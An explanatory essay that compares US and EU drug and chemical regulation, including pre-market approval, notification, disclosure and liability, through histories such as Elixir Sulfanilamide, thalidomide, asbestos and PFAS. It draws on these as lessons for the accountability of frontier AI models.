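# Lessons from drug and chemical regulation for AI accountability

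## What do pre-market testing, disclosure and liability each require?

Governments regulate drugs and industrial chemicals because both can injure people who cannot judge the danger themselves, but they regulate the two differently. In the United States, a company may not sell a new prescription drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the company's tests on people and approved the drug. A company with a new industrial chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and wait for a decision, but need not run new tests before filing. The European Union requires chemical makers to supply safety data, but generally lets them sell without ruling on what the data show. People injured by either kind of product may also sue its maker.

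These arrangements are now reference points in the debate over artificial intelligence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists several proposals for drug-style licensing of AI, including one made to Congress in 2023. Officials and researchers proposed such licensing again in 2026, and the White House itself drew the comparison to drug approval. Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Pre-deployment testing examines a model's abilities and behaviour before its developer releases or uses it. A system card is a document in which the developer reports the results of such tests and the safeguards it has added.

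### Accountability before and after harm

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences, and to bear those consequences. A company that publishes a safety report that nobody can act on has explained itself, but it is not accountable in this sense. Neither is a company that settles a lawsuit on secret terms and never says what it knew.

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, is the main kind of rule that applies only after someone has been harmed. It can still influence what a company does beforehand, since a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid them. A rule that requires pre-market testing, by contrast, applies before anyone has bought the product.

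Carpenter and Ezell instead draw the line at the point when a regulator authorises a product. The difference matters because a regulator that withdraws a drug after the first hundred injuries acts after the drug has been sold and has done some harm, but before it does more.

The burden of proof determines whether the maker must show that a product is safe or the regulator must show that it is dangerous. It matters most when there is no evidence either way, because an untested product stays off the market if the maker carries the burden but stays on sale if the regulator does.

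### Five regimes, from the loosest to the strictest

Under liability alone, a company can sell a product without prior approval, but people injured by it can sue. They have to show that the product caused the harm and, usually, that it was defective or the company was careless. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours tighter regulation, after-the-fact enforcement for AI in the United States tends to start with press coverage, an outside audit, a whistleblower or a consumer complaint. The heaviest work therefore falls on people with few resources, and redress goes disproportionately to those who can attract attention. It often comes too late to repair much of the harm. Causation is also hard to prove when an AI system contains parts from several companies.

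A disclosure rule requires a product's maker to publish or report information about it, but doesn't allow anyone to stop the sale if that information is unsatisfactory. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the US government, but did not make release depend on the results. Disclosure is also limited, according to the AI Now Institute, because the people an AI system is used on are often not the ones who buy it. An employer may read the documentation for a hiring tool and choose a different one, but a job applicant usually has no such choice.

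Pre-market notification requires a maker to tell a regulator before selling a product, and the sale may then go ahead unless the regulator acts. US chemical law worked this way from 1976 to 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2015), a company had to give the EPA at least 90 days' notice, along with any relevant safety information it had or could reasonably obtain. The EPA could then restrict the chemical if it found grounds to do so. *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021) notes that before 2016 the agency could choose whether to review a notice at all.

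Pre-market approval reverses that default. A company may not sell the product until a regulator has reviewed the results of required tests and approved it. Carpenter and Ezell treat the link between compulsory testing and a veto based on the results as the defining feature. Many regulations have only one of these parts. A government can restrict entry to a market without requiring any experiments, or it can require audits or tests whose results don't affect whether the product can be sold.

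The strictest regime adds post-market surveillance, in which regulators collect evidence of harm once a product is in use and have powers to relabel or withdraw it. The FDA receives reports of side effects from doctors, insurers and manufacturers, and it also searches electronic health records for signs of harm. The AI Now Institute judges the agency's powers to be much weaker after approval than before it. Companies have less reason to cooperate once they are already selling a product.

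| Regime | Who must produce evidence? | Who can stop a sale, and when? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | The injured person, after the harm | Nobody before sale; a court can order payment once someone proves a case |
| Disclosure | The maker, on the points the rule names | Nobody, under the rule itself |
| Pre-market notification | The maker hands over what it has; the regulator must show danger | The regulator, within a set period before sale |
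| Pre-market approval | The maker, through required tests | The regulator, for as long as it has not said yes |
| Approval with post-market surveillance | The maker before sale; the maker, doctors and the regulator afterwards | The regulator, before sale and at any time after it |

The order ranks the regimes by legal power, and a higher-ranked regime won't necessarily produce better results. An approval regime with an easy test could let through products that the threat of large damages would have kept off the market. The regimes can also apply together. A US drug maker that has won approval must still make disclosures and report side effects, and it can still be sued.

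### How a new drug reaches the US market

The FDA can block a drug well before it goes on sale, starting with the first trial in people. The company first tests the drug in the laboratory and in animals, generally at least two species, one of them a rodent. Most candidates never get beyond this stage. To test a drug in people, the company must file an investigational new drug application. The FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions* explains that this is technically a request for an exemption from the US ban on shipping unapproved drugs across state lines. Its main purpose is to show that the trial would be reasonably safe, so it includes the animal results, an account of how the company makes the drug and a detailed plan of the trial. The FDA then has 30 days to block the trial, and it can halt one later if new information warrants it. A separate review board, which must have at least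 five members and include lay people, must also approve the plan.

Trials in people come in three phases, for which the FDA gives typical sizes:

- Phase 1 usually enrols 20 to 80 healthy volunteers. Researchers look for the most frequent side effects and often study how the body breaks the drug down.
- Phase 2 enrols from a few dozen to about 300 people who have the disease. The question is now whether the drug works, and researchers often compare it with a placebo or another treatment.
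- Phase 3 enrols from several hundred to about 3,000 people and covers different populations, different doses and use alongside other drugs.

Between the second and third phases of clinical trials, the FDA and the company try to agree on how to run the large trials, so the FDA helps decide how to gather the evidence as well as how to interpret it.

The company then files a new drug application containing all its animal and human data. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. Its published goal is to decide on at least 90 percent of standard applications within ten months, and its goal for priority drugs is six months. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods now start after the 60 days. The trials take far longer than the review, usually several years. Reviewers must decide whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed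 use and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. They also examine the label and the manufacturing methods. Approval is a judgement about a particular use, so the FDA may accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a hay fever remedy.

The amount of evidence a drug needs for approval depends partly on agency policy. From the 1960s, the FDA's standard was two pivotal trials, the trials on which an approval chiefly rests. After Congress changed the law in 1997, many recent drugs reached the market with one. BioPharma Dive reported that the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and a deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced in February 2026 that one trial would be the default. Makary left the agency that May (McGovern, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, 2026), and a later commissioner could revise the default.

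Testing continues after approval because trials are too small to reveal every effect. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has roughly a three-in-four chance of including no cases. The FDA says it monitors drugs after approval because it is impossible to predict every effect, and it requires manufacturers to send periodic safety updates. It can also require follow-up studies. These are especially important when the agency has granted accelerated approval, which can rest on a surrogate endpoint. This is a laboratory finding or physical sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that probably predicts a benefit to the patient. The company must then keep testing to show that the benefit is real. If it cannot, the FDA can withdraw the drug more easily than usual.

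### How a new chemical reaches the market

The US statute for industrial chemicals is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which Congress amended heavily in 2016. A chemical counts as new if it is not on the EPA's inventory of substances in commerce. Anyone who intends to make or import a new chemical must file a pre-manufacture notice at least 90 days ahead, according to the EPA. The notice covers the chemical's identity and structure, intended use, planned production volume, expected releases and human exposure. It must also include existing test data on health and environmental effects. If no such data exist, the EPA uses computer models to estimate hazard and exposure. Companies had filed more than 40,000 notices by 2021, according to Yen and Bowers, which helps explain why the agency needs a quick method.

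Since 2016 the EPA has had to reach a decision on every notice. The EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* sets out five possible findings. The company can start without restrictions only if the EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". The agency must act if it makes any of the other four findings, which are that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, that it may present one, that there is too little information to tell, or that the company will make a lot of it and substantial amounts will reach people or the environment. The EPA can then ban or limit the chemical, and it can order tests. It cannot consider costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable.

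If the EPA misses its deadline, the company can no longer proceed by default. The EPA generally has to refund the fee, but it must still decide, and the company must wait until it does. The current system is therefore stricter than a simple duty to notify, though some chemicals are exempt from the full procedure. The exemptions cover certain polymers, small quantities used in research and, after a shorter review, many chemicals produced at no more than 10,000 kilograms a year.

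Under the European Union's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), a company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). For a new substance, it must do so before production or import begins. *Registration*, from the Irish regulator HSA, summarises the rule as "No Data No Market". According to ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017), the company must file information on the substance's physical properties, its toxicity to people and its effects on the environment, and the amount required grows with the tonnage. The company gathers existing studies first and commissions new ones only as a last resort. From ten tonnes a year, it must also write a chemical safety report, which assesses the risks.

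ECHA then checks, partly by hand, that the dossier is complete and issues a registration number. It does not judge at that point whether the substance is safe. Under REACH, industry is responsible for that judgment. Regulators make spot checks, concentrate on the substances that worry them most, and can restrict dangerous ones later through separate procedures.

Each chemical system has roughly one of the two parts of approval as Carpenter and Ezell define it. The EPA has a veto but often has to use it without test results. European companies must supply the data but can start selling before any regulator has judged it.

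## How did drug law come to require proof of safety before sale?

Early US drug law did not require tests for most medicines or give the government power to block them before sale. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 prohibited adulteration and misbranding in interstate trade, but the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs* notes that it had few specific requirements to secure compliance. The act followed a public scandal that was not chiefly about medicines. Journalists had exposed dangerous products of many kinds, and the final push came from Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about filth in the meat-packing industry, according to the FDA's *Part I*, a chapter of the agency's official history.

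The Act neither required companies to test drugs nor prohibited deadly ones. Soon after its replacement passed, David Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the new law, wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the FDA had been unable to stop the sale of a lethal drug if it met its own standard of strength and carried an accurate label. Claims of cures were also hard to police. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the Act did not cover them, and Congress amended it the next year to prohibit only claims that were both false and fraudulent. The maker of Banbar, a weed extract sold to diabetics, was acquitted under that amendment, although a diabetic who took Banbar instead of insulin would die.

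### A reform bill stalls, 1933–1937

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary in the Department of Agriculture, which then housed the FDA, set up a small group to write a new law. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the group's bill that June. Congress took five years and a day to pass it.

According to Cavers, the bill's opponents had very different worries. Drug makers said it would take away Americans' right to treat themselves. Publishers feared for their advertising revenue. Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic from insecticide sprays, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on these residues. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep its control over advertising, and that dispute killed the bill for the session in June 1936, when the House rejected a compromise by 190 votes to 70. President Roosevelt supported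 reform but did not press for it. *The New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page only once in five years, when it reported a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

The FDA could not legally spend public money to lobby Congress for a pending bill, so it put products on display. A reporter named the exhibit the American Chamber of Horrors. Every product in it was legal, and according to the FDA's *Part II*, they included Radithor, a radium tonic that slowly killed the people who drank it, and an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman.

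Even so, the drafters had not proposed that the FDA check drugs before sale. Cavers thought a licensing system would protect consumers much better if it were feasible, but he believed Congress would never have passed one and doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific problems involved. The pending bills would have made it easier to seize a dangerous drug once it was on sale.

### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

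Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody checked whether it was poisonous, and the law did not require anyone to. A few animal experiments would have shown that it was, as would a search of the medical journals, which had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. The company sent out 633 shipments, beginning in early September.

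Patients, many of them children with sore throats, suffered kidney failure and severe pain for one to three weeks. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 105 deaths, 71 of adults and 34 of children. Cavers, writing the following year, knew of at least 73. Most of the dead had taken the medicine on a doctor's prescription, according to AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food Drug and Cosmetic Act*. Doctors had little chance of spotting the danger because the label did not name the solvent.

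The American Medical Association (AMA) had run a private, voluntary scheme for controlling medicines since 1905, as the FDA's *The History of Drug Regulation* records. The AMA's council had not accepted the Elixir, but Massengill did not need its acceptance to sell it.

On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the AMA, which identified the poison in its laboratory and issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard three days later from a physician in New York. By the time its inspectors reached the company, Massengill had telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, but had not told them it could kill. The FDA insisted on a second, blunter message and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search. At one business they went through 20,000 sales slips. A salesman in Texas told them where his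 stock had gone only after the state authorities jailed him. A doctor in South Carolina said that none of his patients had died, but an inspector who asked around the town found a bottle of the Elixir on a mill worker's grave, where the family had left it by custom, and learned that four of the doctor's patients were dead.

The searchers recovered 234 gallons and a pint of the 240 gallons the company had made and distributed. Patients had drunk the rest, so less than six gallons caused all the deaths. At that rate, the recovered stock could have killed about 4,000 more people.

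The FDA's authority to seize the medicine depended on its name. The word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the medicine contained no alcohol, so the agency could treat it as misbranded. The FDA made 25 seizures on that charge. Ballentine writes that if Massengill had called the product a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to ensure its recovery.

The company's owner, Samuel Evans Massengill, said he regretted the deaths but had met a legitimate demand and could not have foreseen the results. "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part," he added. Watkins killed himself. The court record, the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, shows that the judge threw out some of the charges and that the owner pleaded guilty to the rest and was fined $16,800. By October 1938, families had collected more than $150,000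 in the civil courts, TIME's *Medicine* (1938) reported, or roughly $1,400 for each death. Liability made the company pay, but the prospect of paying had not led it to test the solvent on a few animals.

### What Congress required in 1938

The deaths changed the bill's contents as well as its prospects. Cavers thought the disaster could easily have happened even if Congress had passed an earlier version, since none required a company to show that a new drug was safe. Copeland now introduced a separate bill to keep a new drug off the market until the Secretary of Agriculture found it "not unsafe". Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a more complete bill on the same subject, and Congress added its text, with small changes, to the main bill.

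The FDA's history credits the public outcry with pushing the whole bill through Congress, but Cavers's account suggests a slower and less certain passage. The apple growers were still fighting in the spring of 1938, and they persuaded a House committee to widen the courts' power to block regulations. The Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the 1906 Act than accept that clause. House and Senate negotiators softened the clause, and Roosevelt signed the bill on 25 June, more than eight months after the first reports from Tulsa.

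In the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), Congress defined a new drug as one that qualified experts did not generally recognise as safe for the uses on its label. Nobody could ship such a drug across state lines without first filing an application, which had to contain:

- full reports of the investigations into whether the drug was safe
- its ingredients and composition
- an account of how the company made it
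- the proposed label, and samples if the Secretary asked for them.

The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the Secretary intervened. The Secretary could extend the period to 180 days. The Secretary had to refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe, if the manufacturing controls were poor, or if there was too little information to decide.

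The FDA's history calls this pre-market approval, but the statute set up something between approval and notification. The maker bore the burden of proof, because lack of evidence was a ground for refusal. But if the agency did nothing, the drug could go on sale by default. Copeland's own bill, which the Senate had passed without debate in May 1938, would have reversed that default. Congress did not adopt the stricter rule for another 24 years.

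The Act also let the Secretary suspend a drug's application if later experience showed that the drug was unsafe. A drug that was dangerous when used as the label directed now counted as misbranded, so the FDA no longer needed a labeling error such as "elixir" to act against it. Drugs already on the market were exempt from the new application process, or grandfathered, as long as their labels kept the same claims about use. The FDA had mostly confiscated bad drugs, but it increasingly evaluated new ones, according to *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995).

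Congress also told the Secretary to exempt drugs intended only for investigation by qualified experts. Some exemption was unavoidable, because a company can't learn how a drug affects people without giving it to them. But the Act set no conditions on how the experts ran their trials, and that omission did serious harm in the thalidomide case.

### Thalidomide on sale abroad

In 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States under the name Kevadon. The German company Chemie Grünenthal had been selling it as a sleeping pill since 1957. By the end of the decade it was sold in 46 countries and nearly matched aspirin in sales, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness.

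The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. As a graduate student in 1937, she had worked on a team that investigated the Elixir. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that there were no formal requirements for the data in an application, and that Merrell had offered testimonials where Kelsey wanted clinical results. The company also claimed that thalidomide had no lethal dose. Kelsey's husband, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health, remarked that the same could not be said of any other substance.

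In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal from a doctor whose thalidomide patients had developed nerve damage in their hands and feet. In May she wrote to Merrell that the burden of proving the drug safe lay with the applicant, and that the company had apparently known about the nerve damage without frankly disclosing it. She also asked for proof that the drug would not harm a foetus. A Merrell executive, Joseph Murray, telephoned her superior and called her letter "somewhat libelous", but her superior backed her. Merrell argued that a warning label would deal with Kelsey's concerns.

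Kelsey refused the application four times, each time because the data were insufficient. She had to keep refusing because, under the 1938 law, Merrell could have started selling the drug if the FDA had let the review period run out after any of the company's submissions.

The evidence about pregnancy came from abroad that autumn. Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, had sent questionnaires to the parents of malformed babies, and about a fifth of the mothers mentioned thalidomide. When Lenz asked specifically about the drug, half the parents reported it. He told Grünenthal on 15 November 1961, and the company withdrew the drug from the German market later that month. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently noticed the same link.

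Tantibanchachai puts the worldwide toll at more than 10,000 babies with birth defects. UChicago Medicine reports that about 8,000 babies were born with missing or malformed limbs and that another 5,000 to 7,000 may have died in the womb.

### The Americans harmed during testing

Kelsey's refusals stopped Merrell from selling thalidomide in the United States, but the company could still give it away. While its application was pending, Merrell supplied more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. Merrell called this a clinical trial, but the law did not require the doctors to record who received the tablets or to follow up with those patients. Drug makers at the time routinely asked doctors to try out drugs on patients, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*.

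Poor records then made it hard to warn anyone. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that after the German withdrawal Merrell wrote to only 37 of its doctors, those listed in its application. The FDA did not know about the others, some of whom had passed tablets on to colleagues. Merrell kept its application open until March 1962, and the tablets circulated for months. The government warned the public only after newspapers had done so in July.

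Sources disagree about how many American babies the drug injured. Tantibanchachai reports 17 and attributes all of them to the trial. UChicago Medicine also gives 17 but links only 10 to Merrell's tablets. Some other accounts give 12. The counts may differ partly because some Americans took tablets from abroad. Sherri Chessen, a television presenter in Arizona, took pills her husband brought back from England. Any of these figures could be too low, because the doctors had to keep few records.

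Kelsey's refusals to approve thalidomide very probably prevented a large number of injuries in the United States. But the known injuries from Merrell's own tablets happened under the exemption for testing, where she had no comparable power. The usual account, in which one stubborn reviewer kept the drug out, is therefore incomplete.

### What Congress added in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices, but could not get a reform bill through Congress. *TIME* wrote about thalidomide in February 1962 and *The New York Times* followed in April, on page 37, but few Americans seem to have noticed. Kefauver's staff then found the story of Kelsey and Merrell and leaked it to *The Washington Post*, which put it on the front page on 15 July. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal three weeks later and signed the reform bill on 10 October.

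In the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, the U.S. Congress replaced approval by default with a requirement that the FDA approve each new drug before sale. The FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. Companies also had to prove that their drugs worked, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including trials in people, by experts qualified to judge effectiveness. Critics later blamed the requirement to prove effectiveness for delaying useful medicines.

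The law required proof of effectiveness because reformers already wanted it, but that requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, since the drug was an effective sedative. The change to requiring positive approval before sale was more relevant. It removed the risk that a drug like thalidomide would reach pharmacies because a reviewer was slow or less persistent than Kelsey. Helen Taussig, the American cardiologist who had investigated the injuries in Germany, believed the old system could have allowed thalidomide onto the market.

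The rules on testing responded most directly to what had happened in the United States. Congress authorised the FDA to require:

- reports of animal tests before any trial in people
- a signed promise from each doctor to supervise the patients personally, or through investigators under the doctor's authority, and not to pass the drug on
- records and reports of the results.

The law said the agency "may" impose most of these conditions, which left it to decide how strict to be. But doctors had to tell people that a drug was experimental and get their consent, with a large exception for cases where they considered this "not feasible" or contrary to the patient's interests. The FDA put Kelsey in charge of a new branch to apply the rules, and used its powers to introduce distinct trial phases and comparison groups.

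Companies also had to keep records of their drugs' effects after approval and report them to the FDA, which could withdraw a drug if new evidence meant it was no longer shown to be safe. The Secretary, by then the head of the health department, could suspend approval immediately in an emergency. Congress again exempted some older products. The U.S. Supreme Court later described the main conditions for exemption from the effectiveness rule. A drug had to have been on sale the day before the law passed, and it could not have been a new drug under the 1938 Act or covered by an application under that Act.

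The 1962 law also made it an offence to sell drugs from a factory that did not follow good manufacturing practice. Approving a drug's formula does not protect patients from a contaminated batch. In 2022 more than 300 children in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia died after taking cough syrups that contained diethylene glycol (the Elixir's solvent) and a related chemical, according to *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines*.

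### Medical devices and the Dalkon Shield

The 1938 Act prohibited adulterated and misbranded medical devices, but it did not require their makers to file safety evidence before sale, because its definition of a drug excluded devices. In 1971 the A. H. Robins Company began selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, across the United States. More than two million American women had one fitted. Many suffered pelvic infections, some became infertile, and several died after infected miscarriages. Robins stopped US sales in 1974.

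Two years later Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Manufacturers had to register with the FDA and follow quality-control rules, as Tantibanchachai notes. The law also sorted devices into three classes by risk and required pre-market approval for many in the riskiest class. In 1970, before the Shield went on national sale, a government committee had recommended regulating devices by risk.

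In 1938, 1962 and 1976, a plan for reform already existed, and Congress passed a law after a publicly visible injury. Scholars commonly say that new regulatory laws follow a crisis or tragedy, according to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). But injury was not enough by itself, even when a bill was pending. When the Elixir deaths became known, the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, reminded the public that dinitrophenol, which had been on the market for some years, was still killing and blinding people. Copeland's bill had been before Congress for most of that time.

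## Why did chemical law leave most substances untested?

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in October 1976, less than five months after the medical device law, but the Act did not make companies prove that their chemicals were safe before selling them. It let the EPA order tests and restrict or ban chemicals, but the agency usually needed evidence of danger first, and there was little evidence either way for most chemicals. According to Rothschild (2024), nobody has tested the vast majority of chemicals for safety.

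### Chemicals already on the market

About 62,000 chemicals were in commercial use when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. The Act let companies keep selling all of them without supplying tests, and it set no deadline for the EPA to review them. Stephenson (2006) reported the results to the Senate for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. *Actions Are Needed to Improve the Effectiveness of EPA's Chemical Review Program* found that in 27 years the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of these chemicals. It had banned or restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals: PCBs, chlorofluorocarbons, dioxin, hexavalent chromium and asbestos. Even that list overstates what the Act achieved, because Congress had itself ordered the ban on PCBs and a court had overturned most of the ban on asbestos.

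To require tests, the EPA had to issue a formal rule. It first had to find that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment might be substantially exposed. For the first option, the agency needed some evidence of risk before it could demand more, and for the second, it often lacked exposure data. EPA officials told the GAO that a testing rule took between two and ten years to finish.

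Industry representatives thought the Act gave the EPA enough power. They argued that the agency could order companies to hand over existing data, then decide whether it needed new tests. EPA officials replied that this meant writing two slow rules instead of one.

Companies had little reason to test their chemicals voluntarily. The Act required them to report evidence of a substantial risk to the EPA, but they generally had no duty to submit results showing that a chemical was harmless. A company that paid for a test could therefore create a legal problem for itself if the result was bad, and would gain little if it was good.

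In 1998 the EPA asked companies to volunteer basic data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in quantities of at least a million pounds a year. Companies agreed to cover most of them, but more than 200 still had no sponsor in 2006. The agency returned to compulsory testing in 2009 and had required tests on 34 chemicals by 2013, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*. It had also chosen 83 chemicals for risk assessment, but at its pace then, it would need at least ten years to assess them all.

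### New chemicals and trade secrets

The EPA did better with new chemicals, although their makers did not have to test them either. Most of the notices it received contained no test data, and only about 15 percent included health or safety tests. The agency used models to compare each new chemical's molecular structure with those of better-understood chemicals. Stephenson reported that nobody had validated these models for regulatory use, though EPA officials considered them good at identifying chemicals to examine more closely. About a fifth of notices went on to a full review.

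By 2006 these reviews had led to some action on more than 3,600 new chemicals. Companies withdrew over 1,700 notices, sometimes after learning that the EPA planned to impose controls, and the agency ordered workplace controls or later testing for over 1,300 more. The contrast with five restrictions on existing chemicals suggests that timing mattered a great deal. Before production began, the EPA could ask for data while the company was waiting to sell. Once the company was earning money from the chemical, it could leave the burden of proof to the agency.

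Grandfathering also favoured old products over new ones. A company with a substitute for an established chemical had to file a notice and might face a request for tests, while the maker of the established chemical faced neither. EPA officials said companies often dropped a new chemical if the agency asked for data and the market looked uncertain. Some of the dropped chemicals may have been dangerous and others may have been safer than the ones they would have replaced, but without tests nobody can tell how many there were of each.

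The notice was also a poor indicator of exposure, because the company could later increase production or find other uses without filing again, unless the EPA had written a special rule for that chemical.

Outsiders could seldom check the agency's work. About 95 percent of notices contained something that the company claimed as confidential business information, and the Act generally prohibited the EPA from sharing it, even with state governments. The EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of them. This suggests that many other claims would also have been withdrawn if challenged, although the EPA picked the ones that looked weakest. States could have used the information. When companies and the EPA cooperated with Illinois on a study, state officials found highly toxic substances that belonged in emergency plans, as well as possible breaches of state law.

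### The asbestos ruling of 1991

Asbestos should have been one of the easiest chemicals to ban. Manufacturers used the fire-resistant fibre in insulation, cement and brakes, and breathing its dust can cause lung cancer, scarred lungs and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) dates modern asbestos litigation to 1973, when the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided an insulation worker's case. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. The agency expected the ban to save 148 to 202 lives over 13 years, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

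In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit overturned most of that ban. The judges accepted that asbestos was toxic. Their main objection was that the EPA had not shown a ban to be the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection, as the Act required. The Act listed the agency's options, with a total ban as the most burdensome. The judges held that the EPA had to work out the costs and benefits of each milder measure, beginning with the mildest, and show that none would give adequate protection before it could ban a product. The agency had compared a ban only with no further regulation.

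The judges then went through the rule product by product. By the EPA's figures, the whole ban would have cost $2 million to $5 million for each life saved, but the ban on asbestos pipe would have cost $43 million to $76 million per life, and the ban on shingles at least $23 million to save about a third of one statistical life. The case for banning asbestos brakes was much stronger. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the EPA expected to prevent, and the cost was comparatively low. The court said it would have been tempted to uphold that part if the figures had been the only issue. But the EPA had not studied whether older cars, with brakes designed for asbestos, would stop as safely with another material. It had also declined to assess the cancer risk from PVC, the most likely replacement for asbestos pipe.

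The court's objection about substitutes was fair, since replacing one carcinogen with another may save nobody. Its demand that the EPA analyse every milder option was more damaging, because the analysis needed data that the same Act made hard to get. The judges also criticised the agency for counting only the lives it would save by 2000. Asbestos cancers can take decades to appear, so a longer period would probably have strengthened the EPA's case, but the court would not let the agency rely on benefits it had not calculated.

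The court let the EPA keep its ban on new uses and on products that companies no longer made in the United States. The Environmental Law Reporter (1992) records that the agency then had to work out how this affected the products in the first stage. According to Rothschild, people long considered the Act a dead letter after the ruling. EPA officials told the GAO that the Act's legal standards had generally discouraged them from trying to restrict existing chemicals. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* lists the ruling among the reasons Congress eventually rewrote the law.

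### What 3M and DuPont knew about PFAS

The EPA lost in court on asbestos despite having plenty of evidence, but it lacked the evidence that companies held on PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances). PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that resist heat, water and grease and barely break down in nature. 3M made the two best known, PFOA and PFOS. From 1951, DuPont bought PFOA from 3M to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. Both chemicals were in use before 1976, so the Act grandfathered them.

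Internal documents that emerged in lawsuits show how early DuPont and 3M had reason to worry about PFOA. By 1961, DuPont's researchers had found that it enlarged the livers of laboratory animals. In 1975, two university scientists told 3M that they had found a fluorine compound in blood from ordinary blood banks. In 1981, 3M told DuPont that PFOA had apparently caused eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont then checked seven babies born to women from its Teflon division and found that two had eye defects. Seven births are far too few to show a cause, but the defects were a reason to investigate and to tell the authorities. In 1984, DuPont found PFOA in tap water near the plant and did not tell the people drinking it.

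Much of this became public because of Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a DuPont landfill. In 1998 he called Robert Bilott, a lawyer who usually defended chemical companies. Bilott sued DuPont the next year, obtained a court order for its records on PFOA, and read through more than 100,000 pages. In March 2001 he sent the EPA a long letter describing what he had found. Residents who had drunk the water filed a class action that August.

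DuPont settled the class action in 2004 and agreed to pay for water filters and for three independent epidemiologists to study whether PFOA had made people ill. About 69,000 residents took part. In 2011 and 2012, half a century after DuPont's first results in animals, the epidemiologists reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,500 injury claims. 3M, which had announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS, agreed in 2023 to pay at least $10.3 billion to public water suppliers.

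The Act's duty to report substantial risks also applied to grandfathered chemicals. The EPA accused DuPont of violating this duty by withholding evidence about the pregnant workers and the water supply. DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million, without admitting liability. The duty had done little good for two decades because the EPA had no practical way to know what was in the company's files until a private lawsuit opened them.

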